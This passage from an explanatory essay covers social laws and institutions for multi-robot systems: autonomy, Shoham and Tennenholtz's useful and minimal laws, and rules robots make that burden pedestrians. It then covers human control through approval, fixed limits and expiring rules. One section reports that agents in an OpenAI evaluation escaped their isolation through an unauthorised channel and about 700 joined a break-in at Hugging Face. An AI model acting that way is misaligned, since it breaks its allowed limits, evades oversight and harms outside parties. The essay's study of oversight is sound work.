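Silva, Pereira and Lima acknowledged that their robots lost autonomy because the designer specified every institution in the Petri-net controller. But they also pointed out that a robot could in principle refuse to follow an institution or help to change it, whereas it can't escape the individual behaviours its makers gave it. For example, a designer can make a robot keep right by putting the rule into its basic driving program or by adding it as an institution, but the group could later replace the rule only if it was an institution.

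Roboticists and philosophers often mean different things by autonomy. Silva and Lima quote a working definition from robotics, in which an autonomous agent copes with unpredictable events without help from an outside designer, operator or controller. A robot that carries items all night without human help meets this definition. Some philosophers think an autonomous agent must also act on its own goals, and designers supply all of a robot's goals.

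Silva and Lima also draw on the cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who denied that full autonomy is attainable. On their account, an autonomous agent must be able to form new goals as a means to its existing goals, but it need not be self-sufficient. Social agents depend on one another, whether or not they know it. When a loaded robot meets an empty one in the corridor, for example, neither can get through unless the other moves. An agent can also influence another to adopt a goal that serves only the first agent's needs. So robots that share a corridor lack complete independence even without an institution.

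Suppose a designer tells robots to deliver as many items as possible, and they work out that they should cross in batches. They are now more autonomous in the roboticist's sense, because they can deal with a new kind of jam without calling the designer. They have also formed a new goal, to wait until the last robot of the previous batch is out. But the new goal serves the old one, and writing the rule doesn't make delivery any more the robots' own goal. Silva and Lima mention that a robot's continual effort to keep itself in working order could be a source of goals that are more clearly its own. A robot that has to find its own power would have a stake in a rule that lets robots with low batteries go first, although somebody still decided to build a robot that tries to keep going.

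A group that writes its own rules may gain autonomy while some of its members lose it. For example, a robot that voted for "loaded robots first" and lost has to follow a rule it opposed. Silva and Lima would let robots leave some institutions and make others compulsory. A robot that left would lose its say in how the institution works and its access to the resources the institution controls. Leaving would be little use if those resources included the building's only corridor. If a robot left every institution, the others would treat it as part of the material world, like a box, until a benevolent robot helped it back in.

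### What a rule takes away and what it gives

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied rules that designers fix before a system runs. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one person could write all the programs, and if the programmers ignored one another, the robots would have to negotiate at almost every step. A social law is a compromise in which each programmer accepts some restrictions and can count on the other robots to observe them too.

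A social law lists, for each action, the situations in which it is forbidden. A plan specifies what an agent will do in every situation, and it is legal if it never includes a forbidden action. The designer also chooses what Shoham and Tennenholtz call focal states, the situations that agents may need to start from or reach, such as standing at the loading bay. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law.

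A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but would not be useful, because no robot could reach the loading bay. Having no law might not be useful either, because other robots could block every route.

The researchers first consider robots that can't sense one another. Their law sends every robot round the same loop. The table shows the loop on a four-by-four grid, with the squares numbered in the order a robot visits them. After square 16, the robot returns to square 1.

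| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 (bottom) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the robots move at once, so they stay the same distance apart and never collide. Each one also reaches every square eventually, which makes the law useful. But the law fixes every move, so a robot on square 1 needs 15 moves to reach square 16, which is directly above it.

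Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can have much more freedom. Shoham and Tennenholtz give them a network of one-way streets over a large grid, where the first robot to reach a junction has priority. Inside the blocks between the streets, robots follow a more rigid pattern. They still choose where to go and in what order. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares with relatively few robots, a trip that would take *t* time units on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of length *n* can take up to about three times as long.

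Much of the delay comes from long stops that the law requires to save energy. If robots can start moving again quickly, the designer can drop those stops. When the first move after a stop takes 1.5 time units instead of one, a trip takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would if the robot were alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that building robots that accelerate well may do more good than giving them sophisticated communication.

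A law takes options away from a robot, but it can also increase what the robot can achieve. In the researchers' model, the possible results of an action depend on the law in force, and a stricter law never adds to them. Without a law, a robot that enters the narrow corridor may come out at the other end or get stuck facing another robot. If the law forbids entering while another robot is coming the other way, the robot can no longer enter at any time, but when it enters, it is sure to get through.

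Finding a useful law is NP-complete, like finding a norm that fits a set of records, and the proof uses the same logic puzzle, 3SAT. In the proof, an agent has to get past one state for each clause of the puzzle. To get past "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true", it can perform an action that represents any one of the three options, but the action works only if the law forbids the opposite action. Choosing what to forbid therefore means choosing which variables are true, so a useful law exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

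The search becomes manageable when agents have few options in each state and three further conditions hold: there are few focal states, the plans connecting them are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. If any of these three fails, the problem is NP-complete again. Designers can tolerate a slow search because they need to find only one law before the system starts. Robots that rewrote their laws as conditions changed would have to repeat the search each time.

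### Keeping restrictions to a minimum

A useful law may restrict robots more than it has to. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) call a useful law minimal if removing any of its restrictions, without adding others, would make it no longer useful.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of robots that move between stations on a ring. If every robot always moves clockwise, none collide and each reaches every station. But robots that can see two stations in each direction don't need such a strict law. A robot at station 6 must move clockwise to station 7 if there is another robot right behind it at station 5. If station 5 is empty but station 4 is occupied, it may move on or stay. If both are empty, it may also go back. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that this law is minimal. Letting a robot stay put with another right behind it, for example,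 would mean restricting the robot behind.

The minimal law requires better robots than the law of always moving clockwise, which a robot can follow without vision. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also consider simplicity, which depends on the abilities an agent needs to follow the law. A designer with cheap robots may have to accept a stricter law.

It is also hard to tell whether a useful law can be loosened safely. Deciding whether the law would stay useful if the designer allowed one action that it forbids in one situation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above.

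Fewer restrictions can even leave a robot worse off. In a case adapted from an abstract example by Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, two robots can each cross by a short corridor or a longer detour, and they get stuck only if both choose the corridor. A law that sends robot 1 by the detour is useful, and it lets robot 2 rely on either route. The law is not minimal, because without it both robots can still be sure of getting across by taking the detour. But if the designer lifts it, robot 2 can no longer rely on the corridor, and robot 1 gains only permission to risk getting stuck there. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose a more cautious test, under which a designer may loosen a law only if every plan that was reliable before stays reliable.

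LION, the method that removes norms when only one car needs to give way, has a similar aim. In LION, one set of norms is more liberal than another if it places fewer constraints on the agents. For instance, "give way to cars from the left" is more liberal than "give way to any approaching car".

None of these measures shows who bears the restrictions. "Loaded robots first" and "empty robots first" restrict the group equally, and neither is a looser version of the other, but different robots end up waiting. Who waits may not matter if one company owns all the robots, but it matters a great deal if the loaded robots belong to one company and the empty ones to another. The group could compensate the robots that wait, perhaps with priority at the charging station, if it could trust them to report their losses honestly.

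### Rules a robot can break

A designer can make a regulator's "stop" a hard constraint, which robots always obey, or a norm with a penalty for ignoring it. Suppose a robot is waiting at the corridor with an almost empty battery. If it drives through against the signal, it delays six robots by 20 seconds each, or two robot-minutes in total. If it waits, its battery will run out in the entrance and delay the same six robots by ten minutes each, or 60 robot-minutes. A robot with a hard constraint must wait and cause the longer delay. If the penalty for ignoring the signal is equivalent to two robot-minutes, the robot will accept the penalty and drive on, which is better for everyone. Occasional violations also help a group find out whether it still needs a rule, as they did for IRON.

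Robots can rely on a norm only as far as other robots obey it. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove their guarantees on the assumption that every agent obeys, and they left open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do. If a guarantee depends on 20 robots all obeying, and each independently obeys 99% of the time, it holds only about 82% of the time. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that a robot with a faulty sensor may break a law unintentionally because it has misjudged its situation. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different designers build the robots, some laws may be irrational for a robot to follow.

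The choice between a hard constraint and a norm with a penalty should depend on how much harm a violation could do. If breaking a rule once could injure someone, a hard constraint is better, even though it will sometimes make a robot wait for no reason. If the worst result is a queue, a norm with a suitable penalty is usually better, because no designer can foresee every situation in which a robot should drive on.

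### When a rule suits only the robots

Suppose delivery robots share a pavement with pedestrians and keep blocking one another on a narrow stretch outside a shop. They agree to go through in tight convoys of ten. This saves each robot four seconds, or 40 minutes a day across the 600 robots that pass. But 400 customers a day now wait an average of 12 seconds to leave the shop, or 80 minutes in total. The robots record only how often they block one another, so the rule appears successful in their records.

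The convoys work best if they stay together, so the robots add another rule that once the first robot has entered a road crossing on green, the rest follow, even if the signal turns red. This prevents jams at the kerb, but it would normally be against traffic law.

Both rules could count as useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, because every robot can reach its destination. But their definition covers only the agents in the system, which don't include pedestrians. A designer can't simply add them, because the theory assumes that all agents obey the law. Pedestrians never agreed to the robots' rules and may not know about them, so a rule for the pavement has to work whatever pedestrians do.

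The designer could tell the robots to count a pedestrian's lost minute the same as a robot's. The convoys would then lose 40 more minutes a day than they save, and the robots would reject them. Most people would probably say that a person's minute should count for more, but the robots can't work out how much more from their traffic records. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, propose choosing among candidate norms by how far each one promotes certain moral values and which of these values society prefers. They express the choice as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and test how hard it is to solve. Their method can combine people's preferences, but someone still has to ask people what they prefer and estimate what each rule would do.

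Software agents have already developed ways of working together that harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information about the evaluation system.

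In December 2025, Darius and colleagues wrote that no existing software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. The July incident doesn't clearly contradict this, because the agents were working on an evaluation people had given them. But the agents formed new goals along the way, as Conte and Castelfranchi expected autonomous agents to do. An assigned goal therefore gives people little assurance about what conventions agents will develop to pursue it, or who will suffer from them.

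### How people could keep control

Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over what groups of AI agents are for and which risks are acceptable, while the agents decide how to do the work. He relies on Ostrom's distinction between constitutional and operational rules. Silva and Lima would have let robots deliberate about the constitutional rules of their institutions too. Törnberg's division seems safer for robots on a pavement, because a group that can change its own purpose can also vote to stop considering pedestrians.

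Törnberg's article makes an argument but reports no experimental results. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different institutions, then measuring separately what they achieve and whether they stay within the limits people set. He adds that such experiments can show whether agents keep to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. The experiments with language-model agents described earlier mostly measured whether agents made rules and kept promises, so they offer little evidence about how people could supervise rules that agents make.

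Human approval, which Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget included in their proposal, is the most obvious safeguard. But requiring a person to approve every rule before the robots could try it would be slow. A program that writes rules as quickly as IRON could turn its approver into a bottleneck, as happened with Waymo's staff during the power cut. The approver also needs the right evidence, because "Cross in convoys of ten" sounds harmless to someone who sees only the robots' delivery figures.

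Fixed limits don't require a person on call. The designer could forbid any rule that sends a robot into a crossing on red or keeps a pedestrian waiting for more than three seconds. If the robots travel at one metre per second and each takes up a metre of pavement, including the gap in front, the second limit allows convoys of at most three. Limiting convoys to three robots would not have the same effect, because the robots could send one convoy directly behind another and keep customers waiting as long as before. Limits also cover only the harms that somebody foresaw, and adding too many may leave the robots with no useful law.

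People can object to a rule more easily if they can read it. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal for AI research agents. It keeps its rules in a machine-readable document, records each version, and logs decisions publicly. Robots could publish their traffic rules in the same way, with a translation for people who don't read code. This wouldn't work for habits that robots learn without stating them, such as the self-taught cars' response to signals. Even when a rule is clearly written, its effects may not be clear from the text. The convoy rule, for example, affects pedestrians but doesn't mention them.

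An expiry date limits how long an unforeseen harm can last. If the convoy rule lapses after 30 days, customers lose 40 hours in total before anyone has to reconsider it. With a one-week limit, they lose a little over nine hours, but someone has to review the rule four times as often. All the robots must drop the rule at the same moment and know which rule replaces it, or some will arrive in convoys while others expect to pass one at a time.

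Human approval is probably most useful at the end of such a trial. The robots could check a new rule against the fixed limits in simulation, then use it on the pavement for a week while the operator measures how long pedestrians wait. Whoever decides whether to renew the rule would then know how it affects people as well as deliveries. The delivery company shouldn't make that decision alone, because it gains from faster deliveries while its customers' neighbours wait. Törnberg holds that the people in authority must themselves answer to those affected. Here, that would mean giving pedestrians, or a city council on their behalf, the power to reject the rule.
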